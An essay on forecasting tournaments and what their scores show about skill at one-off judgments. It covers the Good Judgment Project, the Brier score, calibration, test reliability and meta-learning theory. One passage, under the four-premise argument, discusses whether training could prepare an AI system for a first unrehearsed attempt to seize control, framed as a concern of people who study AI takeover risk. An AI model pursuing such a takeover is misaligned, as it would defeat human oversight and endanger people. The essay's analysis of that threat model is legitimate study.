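# Forecasting tournaments as evidence for skill at one-shot decisions in people and AI systems

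## What it means to judge events that happen only once

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which participants give probabilities for many future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Most of the events are political or economic, such as elections, treaties, wars, credit ratings and changes in the price of oil. Psychologists have run these contests since the 1980s to learn how well people predict world affairs and whether some people reliably do it better than others. The results are also evidence on whether practice on many different one-off cases can make a person or an AI system good at judging a new one.

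Two questions from a tournament that began in 2011 show the difficulty. Moore, Swift and colleagues give the wording and dates of both in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. On 8 November 2011, about eight months into the Syrian uprising, the organisers asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president through 31 January 2012. On 9 January 2012, they asked whether North Korea would successfully detonate a nuclear weapon between that day and 1 April.

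The first question resolved yes and the second no, but neither answer was obvious. The Israeli military had expected Assad to fall within the first year of the uprising, and Israel's defence minister kept saying it would take weeks. Assad was still in power in the uprising's fourteenth month, and The Jerusalem Post's *New IDF assessment predicts Assad in power through 2013* quoted a senior officer as saying, "We were wrong." Nine days after the deadline for the North Korea question, Acton (2012), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, still saw only "troubling signs" that the country was preparing a test.

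Both events can happen or fail to happen only once. Nobody can restart Syria in November 2011 a hundred times and count how often Assad lasts until February. Asking the question again later does not help, because by then it concerns a different situation. The forecasting website Metaculus asked nearly the same question in *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024), and its users gave Assad a 70% chance of staying in power through the month. He fled within days, but that has no bearing on whether a forecaster in 2011 had judged well. The North Korean question has also come back. A later version closed in February 2013, when the country did carry out a test, and Good Judgment Open asked another in *Will North Korea next detonate a nuclear device before 30 November 2025?* (2025), eight years after the most recent detonation, in 2017.

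A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast. Someone who gave Assad a 75% chance in 2011 looks sensible afterwards, but so does someone who gave him 95%, and someone who said 40% can reply that the less likely outcome happened. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics who doubted that anyone can assign probabilities to unique events at all. Others answer that every event is unique in some respect, and that the probability assigned to it depends on which past cases one chooses to compare it with.

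A tournament can score forecasts without settling whether a one-time event, such as Assad's survival, has a "true" probability. Its organisers compare the probability each forecaster gave with what happened, repeat this over a hundred or more questions, and rank the forecasters by their total scores. But because each question is about a different event, it is unclear what the ranking measures.

### Where tournaments came from and how they run

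The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the line of work that led to the 2011 contest. Between 1984 and 2003, he ran a series of small tournaments in which 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and they usually lost to simple formulas that extended past trends. But the study was not designed to elicit their best performance. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study had no public winners and losers, and that Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

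The study caught the attention of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A National Academy of Sciences report had also urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. In 2011 IARPA launched a four-year tournament among five research teams, each of which recruited its own forecasters. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, the programme's web page, gives the aim as more accurate, precise and timely intelligence forecasts, through better ways of eliciting, weighting and combining the judgments of many analysts. The tournament covered roughly 500 questions and drew more than a million forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

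*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, describes how the project ran its side of the contest over the first two seasons, each about nine months long. IARPA selected 199 questions and released them in small batches. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, entered a probability for each, and could revise it as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. Three quarters of them were yes-or-no, and most of the rest offered three to five possible outcomes. The wording had to be exact enough that nobody could dispute the result. For instance, a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China meant at least 20 people infected and five dead.

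The researchers recalculated everyone's scores each time a question closed, so forecasters got regular feedback. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of how well they did. The reward for accuracy was a place on a public leaderboard.

Forecasters who choose their own questions could look skilled by answering only the easy ones. For its leaderboard, the project gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of the others in the same experimental group, so that skipping brought no advantage over them. For the research, Mellers and colleagues dropped those filled-in scores and compared each forecaster with the others who had answered the same question.

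The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. A tournament's question distribution is the range of topics, time spans and formats it usually draws on, and IARPA's was limited. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead, and that the organisers tried to leave out near-certainties and remote possibilities by choosing questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. They did not always succeed. One question asked whether Greece would still belong to the European Union seven months later, and a reasonable forecaster would probably have said at least 90%.

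### The Brier score

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to address an old complaint at the US Weather Bureau that, under many scoring systems, forecasters did better by gaming the system than by reporting what they really expected. The score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

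Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance, and it happens. Counting the outcome as 1, the gap is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the score is the square of the gap, 0.0625. If the event had not happened, the gap would have been 0.75 and the score 0.5625. On this version of the scale, 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Brier's own formula instead added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the outcome that the event does not happen. The same 75% forecast then scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Many of the early papers on the IARPA tournament use this version. It gives exactly twice the other figure for yes-or-no questions, but there is no such simple conversion for questions with three or more outcomes.

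Scores on the two scales cannot be compared directly. A score of 0.30 is respectable on the 0-to-2 scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.50, but on the 0-to-1 scale it is worse than answering 50% every time. Even specialists mix up the scales. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues work through a forecast that gives Assad a 60% chance of staying in office. The two-part formula they write out gives 0.32 if he stays and 0.72 if he goes, but they print 0.16 and 0.36, which are the scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

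The tournament scored a forecaster's probability on every day it stood, then averaged those daily scores for each question. Lower scores were better, so forecasters did better by being right early. If the answer to a question turns out to be yes, someone who says 50% for the first half of the question's life and 90% for the second half scores 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, while someone who says 90% from the first day scores 0.01.

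Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 75% can expect a score of 0.1875 by reporting 75% and 0.25 by reporting 100%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

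A good Brier score requires two abilities. One is calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The other is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Brier illustrated the difference with ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella, and would have scored 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale. The actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored 0.19.

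Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, so the 75% for Assad can't be well or badly calibrated on its own. Although each event happens only once, a tournament can measure a judge's calibration because the judge makes hundreds of forecasts.

### From forecasts to decisions

People want forecasts because they have to act, and many actions, like the events in a tournament, happen only once. A one-shot decision is a choice that someone has not made before and will not get to make again. In 1961, President Kennedy had to decide whether to go ahead with an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to Mellers and colleagues, his military chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30% but told him the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean something better. A number would have removed the misunderstanding, but Kennedy would still have had to decide whether to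 invade, and the landing would still have needed planning.

Most one-shot decisions are survivable, as the Bay of Pigs was, at least for the government that ordered it. A decisive act is the extreme case, where success or failure settles a large matter and cannot be undone. An example would be a nuclear first strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's missiles at once.

### The argument in four premises

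Forecasting tournaments may show that people can become good at one-shot decisions through many different one-shot trials, and AI systems could perhaps become good at them in the same way. The argument for both claims needs four premises.

1. Scores over many unique events reveal a stable skill.
2. That skill applies to new events unlike those on which the forecaster was scored.
3. Skill at predicting carries over to acting.
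4. Selection can build the same skill in AI systems, to the point where a system succeeds at a first decisive attempt.

Tournaments directly test only Premise 1, and it could have turned out false. Mellers and colleagues describe the sceptical view that the world is radically unpredictable and that an accurate forecast is a lucky match between events and what the forecaster already believed. On that view, the forecasters who lead after a hundred questions should do no better than anyone else on the next hundred.

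Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it seems. Each event in a tournament happens only once, but many of the events are similar. The list that Moore and colleagues published has more than a dozen questions from the first season alone on whether a named leader, such as Silvio Berlusconi or the king of Bahrain, would keep or lose office by a certain date. A forecaster could do fairly well on these by knowing how often leaders lose office over a few months and adjusting a little for each case. That success is weaker evidence of skill at judging an event with no obvious parallels, or one that the organisers would have left out as too improbable.

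The task changes at premise 3, from forecasting to acting. Forecasters who estimated the probability of Assad's survival did not have to bring it about or prevent it. A forecaster receives a well-defined question from someone else and answers with a number, whereas a person who acts has to find the options, carry one out, and deal with opponents who respond.

Premise 4 extends the argument from people to machines. Selection here means keeping what scored well over many trials and dropping the rest. Tournaments select forecasters this way, and AI training selects a setting of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The premise matters to people who worry about AI takeover because an AI's first real attempt to seize control could not be rehearsed in full, and some people therefore doubt that training could prepare a system for it. Barak and Edelman give a related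 reason for doubt in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out, whereas current training methods work best on short-term goals that can be graded. That doubt would be much weaker if many graded trials of other kinds could substitute for the missing rehearsal.

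## What theory says about selecting judges on many unrelated trials

Mathematics can help determine whether graded trials of other kinds make up for having no chance to rehearse a one-shot decision. Statisticians have worked out how long a record on unrelated events must be to separate skilled judges from lucky ones. Learning theorists, who study what a learner can infer from examples, have worked out when success on many tasks carries over to a new one. Both groups assume that a forecast about a unique event can be good or bad, which some writers on probability have denied.

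### Whether a single event has a probability

Richard von Mises, who developed a frequency theory of probability in the first half of the twentieth century, held that a single event has no probability. On the frequency view, as the statistician Philip Dawid explains in *On Individual Risk* (2014), the probability of heads is the value that the share of heads approaches as the tosses continue without end. A single toss has no such share. Forty-year-old non-smokers as a group may have a certain chance of dying before eighty, but von Mises thought it meaningless to assign that chance, or any other, to one of them. By his reasoning, a 75% chance that Assad would stay in office is also meaningless, because it refers to a single event.

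The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer brought this view into research on judgment. In one of his examples, which Vranas (2001) discusses, a psychiatrist told patients that they had a 30–50% probability of developing a sexual problem on Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, but a patient could take the sentence to mean trouble in 30–50% of sexual encounters. Vranas grants that people may misunderstand the number, but he argues that the sentence lacks a definite meaning only if one already assumes that every probability is a frequency.

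Gigerenzer also questioned a standard finding about overconfidence. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, people who say they are 100% sure of their answers to quiz questions may be right only 80% of the time, and those who say 80% may be right about 65% of the time. Gigerenzer replied that confidence in one answer is different from the frequency of right answers over many, so a gap between the two need not be a mistake. If he is right, calibration would not be a test of forecasters either. The objection is weaker in a tournament, where participants know that the scoring rule turns each number into a penalty. Whatever a forecaster thinks 80% means, the penalty for reporting it is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

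The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti agreed that events have no probabilities of their own. "Objective probability never exists", he wrote in 1931 (quoted in Dawid's *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, 2018). But he concluded that probability must always be somebody's degree of belief, which people can have about a unique event as easily as about a coin. Berkovitz describes these probabilities as "coherent degrees of expectation" in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. Coherence means not accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who would pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Assad stays, and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if he goes, is incoherent, because the two tickets cost $1.15 together and pay out exactly $1.

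Coherence is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gave Assad a 5% chance could meet it too. Dawid stresses in his lecture that de Finetti still thought one coherent forecaster could be better than another, and wanted to find out which by comparing their probabilities with the outcomes under a proper scoring rule.

De Finetti also showed how beliefs about single cases connect with frequencies. Suppose someone is about to see a long series of exam results and thinks every ordering of the same passes and fails is equally probable. De Finetti called such events exchangeable. He proved that this person must expect the share of failures to settle at some value, and that if they learn that value and nothing else, they should use it as the probability that each student fails. The students need not be alike, as long as the person knows nothing that would tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

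This no longer works once one knows details of the individual case. In an example of Dawid's, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One can estimate his chance of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics, and the two estimates will usually differ. Adding detail does not settle which estimate is right, because the more one specifies about Karl, the fewer comparable students remain, until only Karl is left. This is the reference class problem. It also applies to Assad, since comparing him with leaders in general, with dictators facing an uprising or with Arab rulers in 2011 would give different rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises the same difficulty for the risk scores that algorithms give to individuals. Even if 30% of the people in some group with a given score turn out positive, concluding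 that 30% is the right probability for one member requires a further argument, because that person also belongs to many other groups.

Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that one can test a forecaster's calibration without repeated trials and without supposing that any event has a "true" probability. The events can even be of different types.

President Obama gave a probability for a one-off claim after the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He said that nobody had been certain bin Laden was there and that "this was still a 55/45 situation". Nothing about the raid can show whether 55% was right. But if the analysts behind the figure had given 55% to a hundred other claims, about weapons sites, coups and hostages, the number that proved true would be evidence of how to interpret their 55% for bin Laden.

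This test is fair to forecasters because, if they are coherent, they must expect to pass it. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, on any subset of events chosen without looking at their outcomes. He found this awkward for the theory of coherence, because it leaves forecasters no room to doubt their own calibration. A forecaster whose events keep happening more often than predicted must still expect later events to happen as often as predicted.

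Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without feedback on each outcome, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if they regard the events as independent. Tournaments give feedback late. Many questions are open at once, and a single surprise, such as the start of a war, can decide several before anyone has learned from the first. Several misses close together are therefore weaker evidence against a forecaster than the same number spread over several years.

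With enough events, the test can become very strict. In Dawid's weather example, a critic might check only Tuesdays that follow two wet days, or any other subset chosen using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every such test, their probabilities for individual events must converge. Checking groups of outcomes would then determine the right probability for each single event, relative to what the forecasters knew. But the result holds only in the limit of infinitely many events. Forecasts that pass every test may not exist, and there is typically no way to compute them. A tournament with a few hundred questions allows only the crudest checks.

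### Why calibration alone proves little

Two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 30 resolve yes. Forecaster A knows only that about 30% of such questions resolve yes, and answers 30% every time. Forecaster B answers 90% on 20 questions, of which 18 resolve yes, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 resolve yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B knows anything about the individual questions. A's Brier score is 0.21 and B's is 0.12, on the 0-to-1 scale.

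The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score that shows where the difference comes from. In the form he gave it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the split has three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute calibration error and discrimination, one first groups the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

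A has only one group, whose share of yes outcomes equals the overall share, so A's discrimination is zero and A's score is 0.21. B's discrimination is 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.30)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.30)² = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09, so B's score is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

A third forecaster, C, sorts the questions exactly as B does but is overconfident, answering 100% where B answers 90% and 0% where B answers 15%.

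| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

C is obviously badly calibrated, since 12 events happened after it forecast 0%. Yet C still beats A easily, and its faults are easier to repair than A's. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a simple procedure can correct such miscalibration as the forecasts come in. The procedure, which needs no knowledge of the subject, replaces each of C's forecasts with the share of events that happened on earlier occasions when C gave the same number. After a while it turns C's 100% into something near 90% and C's 0% into something near 15%, and C's score approaches B's. Applied to A, it would keep returning about 30%, because A's forecasts don't separate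 likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

The split is less trustworthy on small samples. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that it overstates how much a forecaster could improve by recalibrating. In the extreme case, where someone never uses the same probability twice, each group contains one event, so its share of yes outcomes is either 0 or 1 and the forecaster appears to discriminate perfectly. Analysts can reduce the problem by pooling nearby probabilities, but a hundred questions spread over ten groups still leave an average of only ten in each.

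Discrimination also has more than one dimension, which a single score can't capture. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, can identify 40 of the 100 questions as certain to resolve no, and gives 50% to the remaining 60, half of which resolve yes. D is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.15, worse than B's. But D's forecasts are more useful to someone deciding before each event whether to take a precaution that costs 1 unit, when the event would cost 20 units without it. With B's forecasts, this person should take the precaution all 100 times, for a total cost of 100 units, because even B's low group carries a 15% risk. With D's forecasts, they can skip it 40 times and reduce the total to 60 units.

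Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but that an advantage in discrimination under one rule can disappear under another. Each kind of decision implies its own scoring rule, so the winner of a Brier-scored tournament may not be the best adviser for a decision with very lopsided stakes.

The same paper shows that someone who uses calibrated forecasts for a long run of decisions, and always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, would have gained nothing in the long run by reading every "70%" as some other number. This holds for any bounded set of gains and losses. But the result concerns the average over many decisions, and it also holds for A's forecasts, which don't help with any particular decision.

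### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

A's trick works only for someone who knows the overall frequency in advance. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can choose forecasts partly at random can be certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, even without knowing anything about the subject or the frequencies.

One approach treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the outcomes. The forecaster has to randomize because Nature could otherwise anticipate every forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that an opponent who knows the forecast can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so the forecast is always off by at least 50 percentage points. This strategy fails if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between,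 say, 30% and 60%, and the opponent has to act before seeing the result.

One simple version of the procedure uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each. The tally is the number of events that happened after that forecast, minus the number expected at that probability. The tally for 0% can never fall below zero, and the tally for 100% can never rise above it. So there is always a pair of neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where the lower one's tally is zero or above and the higher one's is zero or below. The procedure picks one of the two at random. If the event happens, the record gets worse when the pick was 40% and better when it was 50%. If the event does not happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds between the two picks, the good and bad effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not the event happens. Over time, the frequencies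 of events settle close to the stated probabilities, and a finer scale brings them closer.

This procedure never uses the content of a question. It would give the same answers about coups as about rainfall if the earlier outcomes had been the same. It does not become calibrated especially fast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the calibration error of such strategies generally shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Still, no calibration test can rule out that the person passing it is ignorant. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also notes that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if they need not carry any information.

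People in tournaments do not follow such procedures, so good calibration in a human forecaster may still indicate care and self-knowledge. But tournament evidence about who can judge new events has to come from discrimination, or from a total score that includes it.

### How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Forecasters can also discriminate well by luck. Psychologists deal with the same problem in exams. In their standard model, a person's observed score is X = T + E, where T is the person's true level and E is random error. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, apply this model to tournaments and use one-on-one basketball as an analogy. A player's points depend on ability, the opponent and chance, so a rematch would hardly ever end with the same score.

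The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from differences in T. It is 1 if scores differ only because of skill and 0 if they differ only because of luck. It also equals the expected correlation between people's scores on two equally long sets of comparable questions.

Longer tests are more reliable because skill accumulates while luck partly cancels out. If a forecaster answers n questions and adds up the scores, the variance due to skill grows with n², but the variance due to luck grows only with n. The Spearman–Brown formula follows from this. If one question has reliability r, then n questions have reliability

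nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula can also estimate the reliability of a short test from that of a long one. As a rough illustration, the Good Judgment Project reported a reliability figure of 0.88. If every forecaster had answered all 199 questions of the first two seasons, that figure would imply a reliability of only about 0.04 for one question, 0.48 for 25 questions and 0.79 for 100. At 25 questions, luck would account for slightly more of the ranking than skill. Forecasters actually answered only some of the questions, so each question was probably more informative than this. If the 0.88 came from 100 questions, one question would have a reliability of 0.07 and 25 questions 0.65.

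These numbers are why a single outcome, such as Assad's survival, reveals so little about a forecaster, while a few hundred can reveal a lot. They can also be used to predict how much the top forecasters' lead should shrink on new questions. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of a field average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. On a second, equally long set of questions, they should average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean if each set has 199 questions, and about 1.2 if each has 25. If the first ranking was pure luck, their average on the second set should be no higher than the field's.

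Predicting how a proven forecaster will do on one particular event is much harder. On the same figures, the correlation between someone's score over 199 questions and their score on one further question is only about 0.18. An endless tournament would measure skill perfectly but raise the correlation only to 0.19, because the score on a single question depends so much on luck. Choosing the judge with the best record is still sensible for a one-shot decision, since it improves the odds, but it remains very uncertain whether that judge will be right.

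Even a proper scoring rule does not always rank the best forecaster first. Suppose every event is a coin toss. A forecaster who recognises this and always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. Others say 60% or 40% at random and have a worse expected score of 0.26. Over 25 questions, each of these guessers has about a one in three chance of beating 0.25. Over 400 questions the chance falls to about 2%, but among a hundred guessers, two on average will still beat the forecaster who always says 50%. Diniz, Salasar and Ferreira faced this problem in their online forecasting contest on the football World Cup, and used simulations to estimate how able their best forecasters were, given that luck might explain the results.

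Comparisons are also misleading if forecasters face different tasks. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so someone who answers late looks better than someone who answers early. They correct for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill together with how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong forecasters from weak ones.

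The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, but tournament questions come in clusters, such as the many about leaders keeping or losing office. A forecaster who simply believed that leaders tend to survive would have done well on most of those in a calm year and badly on most of them in a turbulent one. In the scores, a belief that happens to suit the period looks just like skill, and more questions from the same period make it look more reliable. The sceptics who attribute good records to a lucky match between events and prior beliefs could therefore accept a reliability of 0.88 without changing their view. Better statistics cannot fully fix this problem, so answering them requires scores from other years or on other kinds of question.

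### When practice on many tasks helps with a new one

Learning theorists call it generalisation when a rule that did well on past examples also does well on new ones. Choosing the best forecaster from a field is a simple case, and it gets harder as the field grows, because someone is more likely to lead by luck. Suppose 1,000 forecasters answer 199 questions drawn independently from one source. A standard inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that every forecaster's average Brier score is within 0.16 of its long-run value. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take about 13,000 questions. These are worst-case figures, and the number of questions needed rises slowly with the size of the field, so a million forecasters would need only about 1.65 times as many as a thousand. The same reasoning applies to AI models trained on outcomes, but they have so many possible settings that simple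 bounds of this kind guarantee little.

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) asks when practice on many tasks makes a learner better at learning new ones. In his model, tasks come from an "environment", a probability distribution over possible tasks. For example, recognising one Japanese character is a task, and the whole script supplies an environment. In one experiment Baxter describes, a program used 400 characters to learn which differences between images matter, then applied the resulting measure of similarity, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new characters.

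The learner in the model receives several tasks from the environment and several examples of each. It then searches many possible sets of rules for a set that contains a good rule for each training task. Because this narrows down the rules worth considering, the learner needs fewer examples to find the right one for a new task.

Baxter proves that if there are enough tasks and examples, a set of rules that works well on the training tasks will very probably work well on new tasks from the same environment. If the learner uses the best rule in the set for each new task, then with high probability its average error will exceed the average error on the training examples by no more than a chosen margin. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem's bound is about 130,000 tasks even if the learner has almost no choice of rule sets, and higher if the choice is rich. That many tasks is sure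 to be enough, but a learner may well succeed with far fewer.

The guarantee covers only the average error, and Baxter notes that it does not rule out very bad results on some tasks. If the average error is 5%, up to one task in ten could have an error of 50%. That is tolerable for a weather service, but a one in ten chance of doing no better than a coin toss may not be tolerable for someone who will face only one task.

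Practice on other tasks also does not remove the need for examples of the new one. In Baxter's analysis of neural networks, a learner needs fewer examples per task as the number of tasks grows, but never fewer than it would need if the features that matter were given in advance.

Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, studied how few examples per training task a learner needs. In their main case, each example is a long list of measurements. The same k summary numbers capture everything relevant to every task, but the learner has to discover them, and each task has its own straight dividing line between yes and no. They prove that k + 2 examples per task are enough if there are enough tasks, and that k + 1 are not. With k + 1 examples, some dividing line will fit almost any pattern of answers, so the learner cannot tell when a summary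 is wrong. With one more example, a wrong summary can produce contradictions, meaning answers that no line fits, and the learner can look for the summary that produces the fewest across all the tasks.

In the simplest version, two examples per task are enough. Suppose a government falls when an index of instability passes some threshold. The index combines the same measurements everywhere, but each country has its own threshold. Two cases from one country, a government that fell and one that survived, count against any index on which the survivor was less stable, though they do not show where that country's threshold lies. Pairs from enough countries would reveal an index close to the right one.

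To predict events in a new country, however, the forecaster still needs cases from that country to find its threshold. Aliakbarpour and colleagues put the number of examples needed for a new task at around k/ε², where k is the number of summary numbers and ε is the tolerated error. With three summary numbers and a tolerated error of 10%, that is about 300 examples, compared with five for each training task.

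This has different implications for forecasting depending on what counts as a task. If each unique event is a separate task, a tournament supplies only one example per task, which is too few even in the simplest version, and none for the event still to come. Nobody could then learn anything from a tournament without further assumptions. But one can also treat all the questions as examples of a single task, which is to turn a description of a situation into a probability. A new unique event is then another example of that task, and the forecaster does not need to have seen others like it.

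Any lasting skill at forecasting must therefore rest on rules that hold across events, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, or expecting little to change in a few weeks. Such rules may be enough for many one-shot decisions, but not when the outcome depends on a quantity specific to the case, like the threshold for a coup in a country that has never had one.

### When the new task comes from somewhere else

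All these guarantees require new tasks to come from the same environment as the training tasks. The proofs show that the average over the tasks a learner received is close to the average over everything the environment could have produced, so they don't cover tasks it would never produce. Suppose two possible worlds agree on every election, treaty and oil price but differ on how a nuclear war would unfold. A forecaster would receive the same questions and earn the same scores in both worlds, so the record could not favour the right forecast about the war.

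A small change in the environment does limited harm. If a tenth of the new questions are of a new kind, a forecaster's expected Brier score can worsen by at most 0.1, even if every answer to them is as wrong as possible. But if the only question that matters is of a new kind, this reasoning gives no guarantee, because the score could be anything up to 1, the worst possible score.

Selecting judges on average scores also helps little when the decisive kind of question is very rare in the environment. Suppose one question in a thousand is decisive, and a forecaster gives the worst possible answer to each one. If the worst possible score is 1, this adds only 0.001 to the forecaster's average, too little to change the rankings in a tournament. Selection can therefore keep judges who are excellent at ordinary questions but very bad at decisive ones.

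De Finetti's approach requires the same condition. Someone can treat a decisive event as exchangeable with a set of tournament questions only while they know nothing relevant that sets it apart. Usually they know a lot that does, for example that nobody has attempted anything like it or that an opponent has spent years preparing to prevent it. Knowing this, like learning that Karl is unusually bright, means the old frequency is no longer the right probability for the new case.

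Without the guarantee, one has to argue that the old and new tasks share enough structure for the same rules to work on both. That may well be true, and researchers could partly test it, for instance by selecting forecasters on elections and treaties and then scoring them on epidemics. If they did this for many kinds of question, Baxter's reasoning would apply to the kinds themselves, treated as draws from a wider environment. Success on many kinds would then support the expectation of success on a new kind from the same environment. But the sample size would be the number of kinds, not the number of questions. A tournament with 500 questions on ten topics would count as ten trials, whereas Baxter's theorem requires more than 100,000 to guarantee a margin of 0.1.

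## What tournament records show about lasting forecasting skill

The main evidence on whether leading forecasters keep their lead comes from the first two seasons of the Good Judgment Project. A later tournament repeated the test under stricter conditions.

### Consistency over 199 questions

Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 questions between September 2011 and April 2013. The average forecaster attempted 121 questions. The average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every answer the same probability. Forecasters were on the right side of 50% on three quarters of the days they had an active forecast, while guessing would have put them there on 47% of days.

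Beating uniform guessing takes little skill, because a forecaster who knew only that one in five yes-or-no questions resolved yes could score 0.32 by answering 20% every time. Premise 1 depends on whether the same people keep outperforming others who answer the same questions.

The researchers standardised the scores by measuring how many standard deviations each forecaster's score on a question was from the average of everyone who answered it. They then averaged these figures for each forecaster. A mediocre score could therefore count as a good one if nearly everyone did badly on the question. The project's reliability figure of 0.88 is the internal consistency of these standardised scores.

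The spread of the scores provides a rough check. Standardised scores on a single question have a standard deviation of 1 by construction. If only luck separated the forecasters, their average scores over 121 questions would have a standard deviation of about 1/√121, or 0.09. The actual figure was 0.29, so luck would account for about a tenth of the variance. The remaining 0.9 is close to the 0.88 found earlier. Both figures overstate skill somewhat if luck is correlated across questions, as it would be when many questions depend on the same war or debt crisis.

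A more direct test used only early results to predict later ones. After the first 25 questions closed, when forecasters had attempted an average of 15, the researchers picked the 100 people with the best scores and the 100 with the worst. They followed both groups through the other 174 questions. The top group stayed ahead of the bottom group for the full two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

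That gap is nearly two standard deviations when measured against the spread of forecasters' overall averages, which is 0.29. It sounds modest because it is given in units of the spread of scores on a single question. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap implies a correlation of a little under 0.6 between a forecaster's early and later results, which is about what one would expect after 15 questions if the 0.88 figure is right.

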